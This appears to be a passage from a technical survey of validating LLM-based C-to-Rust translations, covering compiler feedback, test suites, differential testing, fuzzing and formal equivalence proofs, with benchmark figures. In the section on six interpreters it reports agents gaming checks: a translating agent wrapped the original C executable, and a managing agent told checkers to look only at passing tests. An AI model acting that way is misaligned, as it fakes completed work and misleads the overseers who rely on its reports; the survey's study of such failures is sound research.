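Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues took their 20 complex projects from this benchmark. They compared three set-ups. In the first, the model received no feedback. In the second, it received the compiler's error messages after each complete attempt and could try again, up to 20 times. In the third, the compiler also checked the unfinished code while the model was writing it. The last column of this table is the pass rate divided by the compile rate.

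| Model and feedback | Compiled | Passed tests | Passed, of those that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, none | 48.2% | 32.0% | 66% |
| Opus 4.8, after each attempt | 92.5% | 61.0% | 66% |
| Opus 4.8, also while writing | 97.4% | 62.3% | 64% |
| GPT 5.3, none | 53.9% | 35.5% | 66% |
| GPT 5.3, after each attempt | 96.1% | 61.0% | 63% |
| GPT 5.3, also while writing | 98.2% | 61.8% | 63% |

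Compiler feedback nearly doubled the pass rate by getting more code to compile. Among the translations that compiled, the share that passed stayed at about two thirds throughout. This makes sense, because an error message about types or borrowing doesn't show whether a loop runs one time too many. With compile rates at 98%, better compiler feedback can add almost nothing on these projects, so further progress has to come from information about what the program does.

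### C to Rust: systems that also use tests

Several research systems run tests during the translation and give the results to the model. *Translator vs. Challenger* (2026) describes SmartC2Rust as repairing its output using both compiler messages and test results. *SACTOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces one C function at a time with a Rust version, links it into the rest of the C program through the foreign function interface, and runs the project's end-to-end tests on the combined program after each replacement. The first pass keeps C's interfaces and may use unsafe code. A second pass rewrites the result as ordinary safe Rust and tests it again.

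On 200 small programs from two public collections, the best of five models, DeepSeek-R1, completed both passes on 93% of one collection and 84% of the other. Zhou and colleagues also ran the system with GPT-4o on 50 projects from CRUST-Bench, and reported that on average 85% of functions succeeded in the first pass and 52% in the second. The first pass completed 32 of the 50 projects. The team tried the second pass only on those 32, and it completed 8, so 16% of the 50 projects became whole working libraries in safe Rust.

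GPT-4o is an old model by now, and GPT-5 did better on libogg, a library of 77 functions for handling multimedia files. GPT-4o completed the second pass for 53% of the functions and GPT-5 for 78%. GPT-4o had six compile errors in translated functions, while GPT-5 had one. GPT-5's other failures were mostly failed tests and faulty test harnesses.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *His2Trans*, translated ten modules of OpenHarmony, an open-source operating system that already contains both C and Rust. Their system searches the code's history for earlier C-to-Rust migrations and shows the model how those handled similar interfaces. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, every function compiled and the translations passed 94.9% of the tests. Every function also compiled when Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code did the translation without this system, but the pass rate was 80.1%. With the rule-based transpiler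 C2Rust, 99.6% of functions compiled and the pass rate was 67.5%.

Luo and colleagues trained small open models to translate code into Rust, rewarding them for passing tests and for good intermediate reasoning. Training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's share of correct translations from 38.8% to 71.1%, ahead of GPT-4o and far behind GPT-5.4-mini. Without the reward for reasoning, all three models they trained produced more code that compiled but less that was correct, though the differences were at most a few percentage points. They attribute this to the model preferring cautious code that is sure to compile.

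The next table compares the figures. *C2RustXW* calculates correctness only over the programs that compiled, so the table shows its results for single programs recalculated as shares of all programs.

| System and model | Programs | Compiled | Passed | Source of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini (Luo and colleagues) | 515 from xCodeEval | 99.0% | 96.3% | the collection |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Luo and colleagues) | same | 95.3% | 74.4% | same |
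| Trained 7-billion-parameter model (Luo and colleagues) | same | 87.4% | 71.1% | same |
| Direct prompting, DeepSeek-V3 (*C2RustXW*) | 200 from CodeNet | 91.0% | 35.5% | existing tests in a common format |
| C2RustXW, DeepSeek-V3 | same | 100% | 90.0% | same |
| C2RustXW, DeepSeek-V3 | 90 from GitHub | 97.8% | 93.3% | same |
| C2RustXW, DeepSeek-V3 | 6 C projects | 100% | 78.9% | same |
| His2Trans, DeepSeek V4 Pro (Wang and colleagues) | 10 OpenHarmony modules | 100% | 94.9% | the projects or a harness for them |
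| Claude Code alone (Wang and colleagues) | same | 100% | 80.1% | same |

In the rows for projects and modules, the pass rate is the average share of tests that each one passed. A project that fails even one test is not equivalent to its original, and the rates are lower if only projects that pass every test count. C2RustXW's average of 78.9% comes from six projects, three of which passed every test. The lowest-scoring, a library for reading tables called libcsv, compiled fully but passed 16.7% of its tests. His2Trans passed all the tests on eight of the ten modules, and Claude Code did so on five.

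Comparisons across papers are risky because the same tool can score very differently when different teams test it. Zhou and colleagues report that their system, with GPT-4o, passed the tests on 84% of 100 CodeNet programs after the first pass. When the C2RustXW team ran that system with DeepSeek-V3 on 200 CodeNet programs, 25 compiled and 2 were correct. C2SaferRust, which has an LLM clean up C2Rust's output, scored 93% on CodeNet in Zhou and colleagues' comparison, 47% on Wang and colleagues' eight open-source projects and 30% on C2RustXW's six. The teams used different programs and models, and differed in how carefully they ran each other's software. Comparisons are more informative when one team runs several models on the same programs in the same way, as Luo and colleagues and Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues did.

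### What goes wrong in code that compiles

Wang and colleagues examined Claude Code's failures on OpenHarmony and found that some translated functions did less than the originals. One C function notifies another program when a service's status changes. It packs the new status into a buffer, sends it to the registered client and then releases the buffer. Claude Code's version checks its arguments for null pointers and returns the success code without sending anything. It compiles because its types are correct.

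Other failures came from changed interfaces. One OpenHarmony function uses functions that the system provides to write a device's attributes into a buffer that other parts of the system read. Claude Code replaced these functions with its own buffer type, and three of the module's 15 tests failed. Another function loads libraries from a folder particular to OpenHarmony, but Claude Code's version looked in a conventional Linux folder. Both choices would be reasonable in a standalone program. Wang and colleagues' prompt left Claude Code free to choose its own interfaces, so part of the gap between the two systems is due to the prompt.

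Many errors come from library functions that seem to do the same job in both languages. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) examined translations released by eleven systems, including ACTOR, the agent that tests its own translations against the C original. It found 57 defects in 36 of the 149 ACTOR translations it tested. About half of the defects involved reading numbers. When reading an integer, C's `scanf` skips leading spaces and stops at the first character that isn't part of the number, so it reads `" 12"` as 12 and `3.14` as 3. Rust's `str::parse` rejects both.

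Text causes similar trouble. A C string can contain any bytes and ends at the first zero, whereas a Rust string must be valid UTF-8, the standard encoding for text. Nine of ACTOR's faulty translations crashed when the input was not valid UTF-8 or when an expected word was missing.

Some bugs don't involve anything specific to either language. In C2SaferRust's version of `tail`, the command that prints the end of a file, the option `-c 3` should print the last three bytes. The program stores this choice in a new local variable, but the rest of the code still reads the old global one, so it prints the last three lines instead.

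Zhou and colleagues sorted their own failures on CRUST-Bench into five groups:

- names or interfaces that no longer match, such as a function whose capitalisation has changed;
- C constructs turned into the wrong Rust ones, such as a pointer to a pointer that became a list;
- C features that their system handles only partly, such as function pointers;
- violations of Rust's borrowing rules;
- faults in the test harness, which can make a correct translation fail.

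Most errors in the first and fourth groups show up at compile time, and newer models make fewer of those mistakes. Code with errors from the second group often compiles, and then only a test that happens to run the faulty code will reveal them.

### Errors that the tests did not catch

Hassnain found 160 defects in the eleven systems' released translations, 93 of them wrong results or crashes on ordinary inputs. The systems' own checks, which include test suites, generated inputs and proofs, had accepted 86 of the defective translations. For 81 of the 86, the check had never compared the original and the translation on an input that exposes the error. The count of 160 is probably too low, because when Hassnain tested his method by planting bugs in translations that had seemed correct, he caught only 53% of them for one system in the table below and at most 63% for another.

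| System | How it checked | An error that it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| His2Trans | 14 tests of the team's own for the library `buffer` | A function that should append the first *n* bytes of a string appends all of it |
| SACTOR | End-to-end tests | In a poker program, a helper function returns "true" for every card |
| C2SaferRust | Test scripts for command-line tools | `head` loses the last part of its input when it reads from a pipe |

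In the first case, none of the 14 tests called the function. The original project has a test for it, and the Rust version fails that test. In the second, the test printed that it had failed but returned the exit code for success, and SACTOR checked only the exit code. In the third, the test sent the output to `/dev/full`, a special file that rejects all writes, so the test could not detect that 4,095 bytes were missing.

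Unfinished code can pass its tests. At an intermediate stage of Wang and colleagues' system, one module passed all four of its tests although its helper functions for a linked list still contained `unimplemented!()`, a placeholder that stops the program if called. The score stayed the same after a later stage filled in the functions.

Small test suites also hide differences between systems. Besides OpenHarmony, Wang and colleagues used eight open-source C projects with 52 tests in total. His2Trans, Claude Code and C2Rust each passed all 52, although their translations differ greatly. One project has a function that computes a hash, a number that identifies a piece of text. The C version stops at the first zero byte, but Claude Code's version continues to the end of the data, so they give different results for text with a zero byte in the middle. The project's only test cannot call this function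 directly.

Claude Code had also written its own test for the hash function. The test asserts that text after a zero byte changes the result, but in the C code it does not. Habibi and colleagues warn that if the same agent writes the translation and the tests, one misunderstanding of the original can end up in both, and the tests will pass despite the error. Adding more such tests does not remove the problem.

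Habibi and colleagues' remedy is a test suite that exists before the translation begins and that the agents may not change. Only one agent runs it. The agents that write code receive the pass and fail counts and a description of what is wrong, but not the tests. This makes it harder to write code that merely satisfies the tests, though error messages can still reveal expected values. Another agent, which cannot edit the code, compares the translation with the original piece by piece, and anything it finds missing becomes a new task. They added this comparison because a program can pass every test while lacking a component that no test uses.

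Hassnain surveyed 34 C-to-Rust systems that use LLMs. In 25 of them, the repair loop runs the translation on test inputs, but only six of those 25 report results on inputs the loop had not already used. The other 19 may have revised a program until it passed the same tests that later produced its score.

Hidden tests catch some defective translations but can miss others. ACTOR's score comes from tests that its agent never sees. These tests rejected 10 of the 36 defective translations that Hassnain found and passed the other 26.

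As in CRUST-Bench, AdaTrans's expected answers are sometimes wrong. AdaTrans translates short programs like those on the exercise site LeetCode, and repairs each translation by comparing its output with the expected answer. For 7 of the 100 problems that Hassnain tested, the C program did not produce the expected answer. Three translations of these programs matched the expected answers and so differed from the C code they were supposed to reproduce.

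### Code that the model may have seen before

A model can also score well by reproducing a solution from its training data instead of translating the program. Many of these results come from test collections that have been public for years, and their problems often have published solutions in several languages. Luo and colleagues chose their 515 test programs partly because each came with an existing Rust version. C2SaferRust translates the GNU project's standard command-line tools, which volunteers had already rewritten in Rust before LLMs could do it. Wang and colleagues kept each module's own history out of the examples they showed the model, but they acknowledge that public copies and similar modules could still have revealed the answer.

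Luo and colleagues also tested their models on 100 functions from Huawei's private code, which should not have been in any model's training data. Before they trained it, a model with 7 billion parameters produced Rust that compiled for 67.6% of the xCodeEval programs and 20% of the Huawei functions. After training, the figures were 87.4% and 54%. Memorisation of benchmark programs is probably not the main reason for the lower Huawei scores, because the same models did even worse on 107 functions from the Linux kernel, which has been public for decades. Only 10.3% of those compiled before training and 38.3% after. More likely, the Huawei and kernel functions are harder because they depend on a large system around them, while a typical benchmark program stands alone. Either way, scores from exercise collections are a poor guide to how a model will do on a company's own code.

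The Huawei and kernel functions came without tests, so Luo and colleagues could report only how many translations compiled. Their training data had also lacked tests, so they had an LLM write five inputs for each C function, ran the function on them, and used the recorded outputs as the expected answers. Because these answers come from the original program, they cannot contain a model's misreading of it. However, the LLM still chose the inputs, and five will miss most of the errors described above.

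## Differential testing: running the original and the translation side by side

Differential testing can use far more inputs than the five per function that Luo and colleagues recorded. Its results depend on which inputs it uses and which effects it compares.

### Building a harness

Programmers call the code that runs both versions and compares them a harness. For a command-line program, the harness can start both executables with the same arguments and compare what they print. To compare single functions, it has to call into both languages, usually through the foreign function interface. This harness tests the `to_int` function used earlier:

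```rust
unsafe extern "C" {
    #[link_name = "to_int"]
    fn c_to_int(f: *const Frac, out: *mut i32) -> i32;
}

fn compare(num: i32, den: i32, old: i32) {
    if num == i32::MIN && den == -1 { return; }
    let f = Frac { num, den };
    let (mut c_out, mut rust_out) = (old, old);
    let c_ret = unsafe { c_to_int(&f, &mut c_out) };
    let rust_ret = to_int(&f, &mut rust_out);
    assert_eq!((c_ret, c_out), (rust_ret, rust_out));
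}
```

(`Frac` also needs the mark `#[repr(C)]`, which makes Rust lay out its fields in memory as C does.) The test runs as follows:

1. A C compiler builds the original as a library, and the harness links to it under the name `c_to_int`.
2. A generator supplies a numerator, a denominator and an old value for the place where the answer goes.
3. The harness skips −2,147,483,648 divided by −1, which C leaves undefined.
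4. It calls both versions and gives each its own copy of anything the function may change.
5. It compares the return values and the numbers left in `c_out` and `rust_out`.
6. If they differ, the repair loop sends the model the input and both results, and the harness runs again on the model's next version.

The old value of `out` matters when the denominator is zero. A faulty translation that writes 0 to `out` in that case still returns −1, as the C version does, so a harness that compared only return values would accept it. This harness also compares `out`, so it rejects the translation unless the old value was already 0.

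The two versions of `to_int` take matching types, but a translation into ordinary Rust often replaces a C pointer and a length with a list. The harness then has to convert the data. Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *SYZYGY*, state the test as an equation. If $f_C$ is the C function, $f_R$ its translation and $t$ the converter, then for every test input $x$

$$f_R(t(x)) = t(f_C(x))$$

The test converts a C input to Rust and runs the Rust version on it. The result must match the C version's output after that output is converted to Rust. In one system an LLM writes the converters, and a bad converter can hide errors. For example, if it turned every list into an empty one, a function that returns its list unchanged would pass as a translation of a sorting function.

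*IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes Intel's translation system, which converts C data to Rust and back and checks that nothing has changed. This would expose a converter that empties lists. Arvinte and Cornelius warn that a single LLM call writes both the converters and the checks, so the model could still produce converters that do nothing and checks that always pass.

### Replaying recorded calls

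Random inputs work for a function that takes two integers, but they don't work for one that expects a half-built data structure whose parts must be consistent with each other. The usual solution is to run the whole program on sensible inputs and record the arguments and results of each internal function.

*Scalable, Validated Code Translation of Entire Projects using Large Language Models* (Zhang, David and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to check translations of Go projects into Rust. Its tool, Oxidizer, makes every Go function log its arguments, its results and any changes it makes to its arguments or to global variables. Oxidizer then runs the project's unit tests to fill the logs, and each translated function has to reproduce the logged results. While one function is under test, the functions it calls run as the original Go code, so a failure points to that function alone.

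The team tested Oxidizer with Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on eight projects, the largest with 780 functions. On average, 98% of functions compiled and 73% reproduced their recorded results. A function the unit tests never called counted as a failure, so some of the other 27% may be correct. In one library, the tests never called about a third of the functions, which accounts for most of its failures. Other functions had real errors, such as a wrong operator or a call to the wrong function. Having the model rewrite functions that failed the comparison repaired 20 functions in three projects and none in the other five.

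Oxidizer could not confirm a correct translation of a function that puts a list in random order, because even two runs of the original would give different results. If the Go function returns an error, Oxidizer requires the Rust function to return one too, but it can be a different error.

Syzygy, a system by Shetty and colleagues, does something similar for C. Its main test was Zopfli, a Google compression library with about 3,000 lines and 98 functions. The team translated it into safe Rust with OpenAI's o1 models for about $2,500. They ran the C library on 26 inputs and recorded its internal function calls. From the recordings, they also learned which pointers could be null and which sometimes overlapped, and the model used this to choose Rust types. When the team left out the comparisons, the pipeline cost under $100 and produced a version that compiled but crashed on the input "Hello,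 World".

The 26 inputs ran 88% of Zopfli's lines and 70% of its branches (the alternative paths at each decision in the code). When the team ran the finished translation on a million larger and more varied inputs, some crashed it. The fault was in a function that decides where to split the data, and the recorded calls had not exposed it. The model fixed it with a small change, and the translation then passed on all million inputs. The team found another error, in a macro, by hand because Syzygy generates tests only for functions.

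### Searching for inputs that disagree

Recorded calls cover only what the program's tests already do. A fuzzer generates inputs automatically, and most fuzzers keep and vary the inputs that reach new code. Fuzzing only the new version, as Bun's team did with its parsers, finds crashes but not wrong answers, while differential fuzzing finds both because it compares the two versions' outputs on the same inputs.

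Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering*, evaluated differential testing at the engineering company Bosch. Their system generates a harness from each C function's parameters, return type and global variables. It then fuzzes both versions until it finds a difference or runs out of time, ignoring crashes that also occur in the C code. The 50 C files they used averaged 40 lines, and 30 came from Bosch's own automotive software.

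The team counted a file as solved if at least one of five runs with GPT-4o mini succeeded. With one attempt per run, 88% of files compiled and 69% also passed the fuzzing. One round of feedback raised these figures to 98% and 78%. Three more rounds raised the share that passed the fuzzing only to 79%. Most files longer than roughly 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that LLMs process) failed.

Weiss and colleagues also rewrote the C files in 51 ways without changing the programs' behaviour, such as by renaming variables. Most rewrites had little effect on the average result, but translating several variants and keeping any translation that passed raised the success rate by up to 9%. But every extra candidate is another chance for a wrong translation to pass an imperfect check, so a system that tries many candidates needs a stricter check.

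An agent can also choose the inputs, as ACTOR's does when it tests its translation against the original. Schesch and Ernst's *Agentic translation of C to Rust* describes a prompt in which the C code is "always the ground truth". The agent starts with small utility functions, works up to the functions that call them, and repeats this for each build configuration.

This freedom helps explain the defects that Hassnain found in ACTOR's translations. If a model mishandles a detail of how C reads numbers when translating, the test inputs it generates may well miss that detail too.

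*Adversarial Agent Collaboration for Correctness Improvements of C to Safe Rust Translation* (2025) describes ACToR, a separate system with nearly the same name. One agent translates the program, and a second agent has to find three new inputs that are valid for the C program and that the Rust version gets wrong. Inputs on which the two versions agree do not count, so the second agent cannot fill the test suite with easy cases.

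LAC2R uses an LLM to identify arguments on which the C and Rust functions would behave differently, a method its developers call virtual fuzzing. The LLM also writes a diagnosis, and a tree search organises the repairs that follow, according to the paper's abstract, which Levine (2025) posted to the newsgroup comp.compilers. The abstract reports that this works on large real-world programs. An LLM may think of a rare case that random inputs would miss, but someone has to run both functions on that input to confirm its prediction.

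### Six interpreters that passed every test

*Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) reports that ACToR's translations of command-line programs of several hundred lines passed over 90% of tests. The paper's own system, Reboot, translated six interpreters of 6,000 to 23,000 lines. An interpreter's possible inputs are all the programs that anyone could write in the language it runs.

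Reboot first removes features from the C interpreter one at a time. The smallest version of mujs, a JavaScript interpreter, can only print text. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate that version, then restore the features one by one and run the tests after each step. Translating each interpreter took 28 to 90 hours and cost $460 to $1,780. A person stepped in 1 to 11 times per program, for about five minutes each time.

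All six translations contain no unsafe blocks and passed every test that Reboot had. Before looking at any translation, one of the researchers spent 10 to 20 hours per program building a second test suite, using the original C program's output as the expected output. Reboot had no access to these tests, and the team ran them only after the translations were finished. The table gives the share of these tests that the translations passed, and the share passed when the team had the agents translate the whole interpreter at once.

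| Interpreter | Language it runs | Unseen tests passed, feature by feature | Unseen tests passed, all at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| wren | Wren | 91.8% | 85.6% |
| awk | Awk | 78.8% | 71.9% |
| gnu-bc | calculator language | 78.6% | 67.5% |
| mujs | JavaScript | 74.8% | 65.6% |
| picoc | subset of C | 69.5% | 49.0% |
| pocketpy | subset of Python | 61.6% | did not finish |

The original tests ran between 74% and 88% of the lines of each C program. For mujs, the team also used the official JavaScript conformance suite. The C version passes 9,853 of its tests. Of those, Reboot's translation passes 8,268, or 84%, and the version translated all at once passes 36%, even though both translations had passed all 187 tests available during translation.

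When the agents had to translate all of pocketpy at once, they cheated. The translating agent produced a program that ran the original C executable. Comparing outputs cannot expose this, because both sets of outputs come from the same program, so a harness should run the translation somewhere it cannot reach the original. The system caught the cheating by other means, but in a second attempt the managing agent told the checking agents to look only at tests that already passed.

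### TRACTOR and Intel's tests

Much of this work is part of TRACTOR, a programme run by DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency. DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust* sets the goal of automatically translating C into Rust of the quality and style a skilled Rust developer would produce. A team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluates the systems and publishes the benchmark projects. DARPA funds both Intel's system and Schesch and Ernst's.

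Wallach (2026), who manages TRACTOR, gave a small example in a keynote at the security conference NDSS. A C program copies its argument into an eight-byte buffer and prints a welcome if the text is "s3cr8tpw". A long argument overflows the buffer and can overwrite the variable that records whether the password was right. The Rust version, written by Google's Gemini, compares the argument with the password directly. The programs can behave differently on long arguments, but the translation isn't at fault, because the C program's behaviour is undefined for those inputs.

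Even the correct password is too long, because C adds a zero byte after its eight characters and the ninth byte doesn't fit. The C program's behaviour is therefore undefined on the one input it was meant to accept, and a Rust program that never printed anything would count as equivalent to it. Gemini's version does what the programmer evidently intended. In a case like this, someone has to repair the C before it can serve as an oracle.

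TRACTOR's tests check only defined behaviour, according to Arvinte and Cornelius. Intel's system, IDEAS, replaces one C function or data structure at a time with safe Rust. A wrapper lets the remaining C code call the new Rust, and the tests run on the mixed program. TRACTOR's second set has 80 projects, some with only one test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 73 of them without feedback from these tests and 75 with it, while GPT-5.4 completed 63 without it and 70 with it.

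Schesch and Ernst report that ACTOR passed 277 of 338 TRACTOR cases. Of the 61 failures, 48 were configurations of the signature program SPHINCS+. C2Rust's version of SPHINCS+ compiled but failed in all 128 configurations, because the C files declare one function both with and without a return value, and C2Rust copied both declarations literally. The Intel and ACTOR teams measured their own scores on Lincoln Laboratory's projects, so these are not official evaluation results.

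Many C projects lack good tests, so Intel had Claude Mythos Preview write some for 68 of the C libraries. The model saw only the C code, so a translator's misreading of the C could not affect the tests. It was told to run every branch through the library's public functions without triggering undefined behaviour, which the harness would detect. On average, the tests reached 88% of branches and cost $13 per library. IDEAS did as well with feedback from these tests as with feedback from tests written by experts. The largest of the 68 libraries had about 3,500 lines.

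Intel also ran IDEAS without any tests on a larger program, a command-line tool based on the Git library libgit2, about 112,000 lines of C. The resulting safe Rust compiled and `git help` worked, but `git blame` crashed immediately. The translation compared the addresses of two objects instead of their contents, and it had left several file functions empty. A developer with a coding agent fixed these problems in eight hours, for about $6.50 in model costs, and then confirmed that `git blame` was bit-exact on Git's own repository.

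### What a million matching results establish

Suppose that a generator draws inputs independently at random, and that the translation is wrong on a fraction $p$ of the inputs that it makes. The chance that $n$ inputs in a row all match is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% for a million inputs gives the 95% upper bound on $p$:

$$(1-p)^{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx \frac{3}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

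If the translation failed more than 3 times in a million, a million random tests would have less than a 5% chance of all matching. For any large number of tests $n$, the corresponding bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. For only five random inputs, the exact formula gives a bound of 45%.

Whether 3 in a million is good enough depends on how the program is used. A service that handles ten million similar requests a day could get 30 of them wrong and still be within the bound.

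The bound applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. If a generator makes strings of letters and digits, a million matches give no evidence about strings that contain a zero byte. The bound also allows errors on rare inputs. A version of `to_int` that is wrong only for the numerator −2,147,483,648 satisfies it easily, but a program that uses that number to mean "no value" would get a wrong answer each time it did so. Symbolic comparison, which treats the input as an unknown instead of sampling it, can cover such cases.

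The calculation also requires inputs that were not used to repair the translation. Syzygy's million inputs do not quite meet this condition, because some of them exposed the crash and the team reran the same set after fixing it. One small repair probably changes little, but after many rounds of repair against the same inputs, a perfect score gives no bound at all, and testers need to draw a new set.

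Even a million inputs can leave code unexecuted. Syzygy's tests missed 17% of Zopfli's branches, though about a third of those are error-handling code that should never run. The final comparison checked that both versions compressed the data by the same ratio, which is looser than comparing the bytes, since two files of the same size can have different contents.

### What matching outputs can hide

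A harness that makes one call and compares the results can miss a difference in how the two programs handle memory. Suppose a C function `set_name(user, name)` stores the pointer it receives, and the Rust version stores a copy of the text. Both return 0, and both records show the right name. If the caller later changes the text, the name changes in the C program but not in the Rust one. To catch this, the harness would have to make the call, change the text and read the name again.

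A translation can produce the same output as the original but take longer or use more memory. Shetty and colleagues' Rust version of Zopfli is up to 3.67 times slower than the C. Five of Reboot's six interpreters are slower than the originals, typically by 28% to 51% on a test. Reboot's version of mujs also never frees objects that refer to one another in a circle, whereas the C version's garbage collector does. A short test ends before this matters, but a server that runs for weeks could run out of memory. In cryptography, timing can be a security requirement. A password check that stops at the first wrong character gives the right answers, but an attacker can measure how long it takes and guess the password one character at a time.

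If a function takes another function (a callback) as an argument, the harness has to supply one. Real callbacks may read or change the object the caller is working on, so the harness should supply callbacks that do this, even though one that does nothing is simpler. It should also compare how often, in what order and with what arguments each version calls them.

When several threads share data, the result can depend on which thread runs first, so the original may give different answers on two runs with the same input. A difference between the original's output and the translation's therefore does not prove an error, and a match may be coincidental. Syzygy excludes programs with threads. For threaded programs, a harness can check properties that every valid result must have, such as no lost or duplicated records, or can force both versions to follow the same schedule.

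**Undefined behaviour that gives the right answer.** The harness above gives `out` its own memory, so it never makes the call `to_int(&q, &q.den)`, which is legal in C but undefined with Rust references. If it did, the results would probably still match until the optimiser relied on the aliasing guarantee that the call breaks. It helps to test the optimised build that users will run, and to repeat the tests after every compiler upgrade. Builds can also differ without any undefined behaviour. One input to Reboot's mujs overflows an integer, which makes the debug build panic while the release build wraps the number around and continues, so testing only one build would miss the difference.

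## Formal checks: proving that two programs behave the same

Random tests will probably miss an error that affects a single input, like the one in the port of `to_int` that removes the signs before dividing. A formal check can find it because it treats the input as an unknown and reasons about all its values together. The same mistake is easier to follow in a function of one integer. Suppose the C version is `return x / 2;` and this is the translation:

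```rust
fn half(x: i32) -> i32 {
    let r = x.abs() / 2;
    if x < 0 { -r } else { r }
}
```

Symbolic execution runs both versions on a symbol $X$, which stands for any 32-bit integer:

1. The C version has no branches, so its result is the formula $X/2$.
2. The Rust version has a branch, and the tool follows both sides. The result is $-(|X|/2)$ when $X < 0$ and $|X|/2$ otherwise.
3. The tool passes each case to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints. In the first case the constraints are $X < 0$ and $-(|X|/2) \neq X/2$.
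4. The solver works with the 32 bits of $X$, so it takes overflow into account. In an optimised build `abs` returns −2,147,483,648 unchanged, and the solver reports this value as a counterexample.

If the translator then changes the body to `x / 2`, the solver finds that no value satisfies the constraints. The tool has therefore proved the two versions equal on all 4.3 billion inputs without running either function on an actual number.

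Loops make this harder. The following C function counts the digits of a positive number:

```c
int digits(int n) {
    int d = 1;
    while (n >= 10) { n /= 10; d++; }
    return d;
}
```

The number of rounds depends on `n`, which is unknown. Bounded model checking replaces the loop with a fixed number of copies of its body and checks every input that finishes within them. Four copies cover numbers up to 99,999, so a translation that wrongly returned 5 for every longer number would still pass. Nine copies are enough for any 32-bit integer. The tool can confirm this with an unwinding check, in which the solver looks for an input that would start a tenth round. If no such input exists, the bounded check is a full proof.

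When a loop runs over a list that can be any length, no fixed number of copies of the loop body covers every case. The proof then needs an invariant, meaning a statement that holds at the start of every round, and an argument that each round preserves it.

### Converting the original into Rust

Yang, Takashima and colleagues (2024), in *VERT*, describe the Claude 2 experiment mentioned earlier, in which far more C translations passed a bounded proof than a full one. Their tool avoids comparing two languages by converting the original program into Rust as well:

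1. A standard compiler turns the source into WebAssembly, a low-level instruction format that web browsers can run. Most major languages have such a compiler, so the method also works for C++ and Go.
2. A program called rWasm converts the WebAssembly into Rust. The result reads like assembly code, but it should behave as the original does, so it serves as the oracle.
3. An LLM writes a readable Rust translation from the source.
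4. A harness gives both Rust versions the same input and requires the same output. It tries random inputs first. Then Kani, a model checker for Rust, makes a bounded check, followed by one with higher bounds and the unwinding check switched on. Each stage has 120 seconds.
5. If a stage fails, the LLM receives any counterexample and tries again, up to 20 times.

Counterexamples raised the number of C translations that passed the bounded check from 29 to 193. Full proofs were rare in every language, with 19 for 569 C++ programs and 9 for 341 Go programs. Loops were the main obstacle, and 86% of the programs that Kani failed to verify explicitly loop over their input. Even a full proof can miss differences on longer lists, because the harness generates lists only up to the length in one sample call.

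Yang and colleagues also tried 14 pointer-heavy programs based on real C projects, the longest 158 lines. Seven translations passed the random tests and two passed the bounded check. For five that Kani could not finish checking, the team used Verus, a verifier in which a person writes the invariants, and proved three of them. One of the three, a 15-line function that reads an integer from text, needed 92 lines of specification and supporting proof.

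### Comparing formulas without a solver

*RustAssure* (Bai and Palit, 2025) compiles the C and Rust versions to LLVM's intermediate language. The symbolic execution engine KLEE then derives a formula for each value that a function returns or writes through a pointer. RustAssure represents each formula as a graph and counts the edits needed to turn one graph into the other, so a count of zero means the formulas match.

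In one example, the C function `u8fold` takes a single integer, a character's Unicode number, and converts it to lower case. For one range of characters, this means adding 40. The Rust formula has extra steps that widen the number to check for overflow, and the tool removes them before it compares the graphs. The tool does not remove every harmless difference. For example, $x + x$ and $2x$ are always equal but have different graphs, so it would take a solver to show that they agree.

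The team used GPT-4o to translate 176 functions from five C libraries, and 158 compiled. Of the 328 output values in those functions, 237 (72%) had matching formulas. The team checked the mismatches by hand for two of the libraries, and 85% to 89% were real errors.

One real error was in a function that decodes text. If the second byte of a character is invalid, the C version returns −1 and stores the first byte in its output variable. The Rust version also returns −1 but stores a half-decoded value. The library's own tests check only the return value.

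RustAssure is better at finding errors than at ruling them out. It stops after 180 minutes per function, gives list arguments a fixed length of 100 and replaces the results of external functions with unknowns. Across the libraries and models, KLEE reached between 72% and 96% of the instructions in the Rust code, so a matching formula doesn't show that the two programs behave the same on the paths KLEE missed.

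### Kernel programs, where loops must end

Linux accepts an eBPF program only after checking that it will finish, which removes the worst problem with loops. C and Rust versions of these programs also compile to the same bytecode format. *Heimdall* runs the bytecode of both versions symbolically and uses the solver Z3 to look for a difference in the return value, in the events the program sends out, or in its maps, the tables where eBPF programs keep data. To compare maps of any size, it also treats the key as an unknown and has the solver search for one that is present in only one map or has different values in the two.

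Heimdall proved the translations equivalent for 109 of 115 programs from public projects, under the conditions described earlier for helper calls and unset memory. It proved three others equivalent for only some of their entry points. The last three were left undecided because symbolic execution or the solver exceeded its limits. The tool follows at most 50,000 paths per program. On average, each successful translation took 17.7 minutes and cost $3.04.

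On 51 of the harder programs, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 produced Rust that compiled every time, but only 11 of the translations were equivalent to the original programs. When the same agent could use Heimdall's checks, 50 were equivalent. Unlike a test score, a proof remains reliable when the LLM has revised its code to pass the check, because the proof covers every input its theorem allows.

A counterexample shows that two programs differ but not which one is wrong. Heimdall has an LLM decide, and stops if the C program seems to be at fault. This turned up nine bugs in the C programs, and the projects' developers have fixed eight. One bug came from writing `sizeof(&data)` instead of `sizeof(data)`. The program requested only 8 bytes of a command's name, the size of a pointer, although the buffer had room for 16, so long names were truncated.

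### Proofs written by an LLM

Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026), in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, remove the loop bound by having AI agents find the invariants. Their tool, R2C2, tries to prove that every behaviour of the Rust program $R$ is also a behaviour of the C program $C$:

$$\text{Beh}(R) \subseteq \text{Beh}(C)$$

Undefined behaviour counts as every possible behaviour, so this formula leaves the translation the same freedom as Leroy's.

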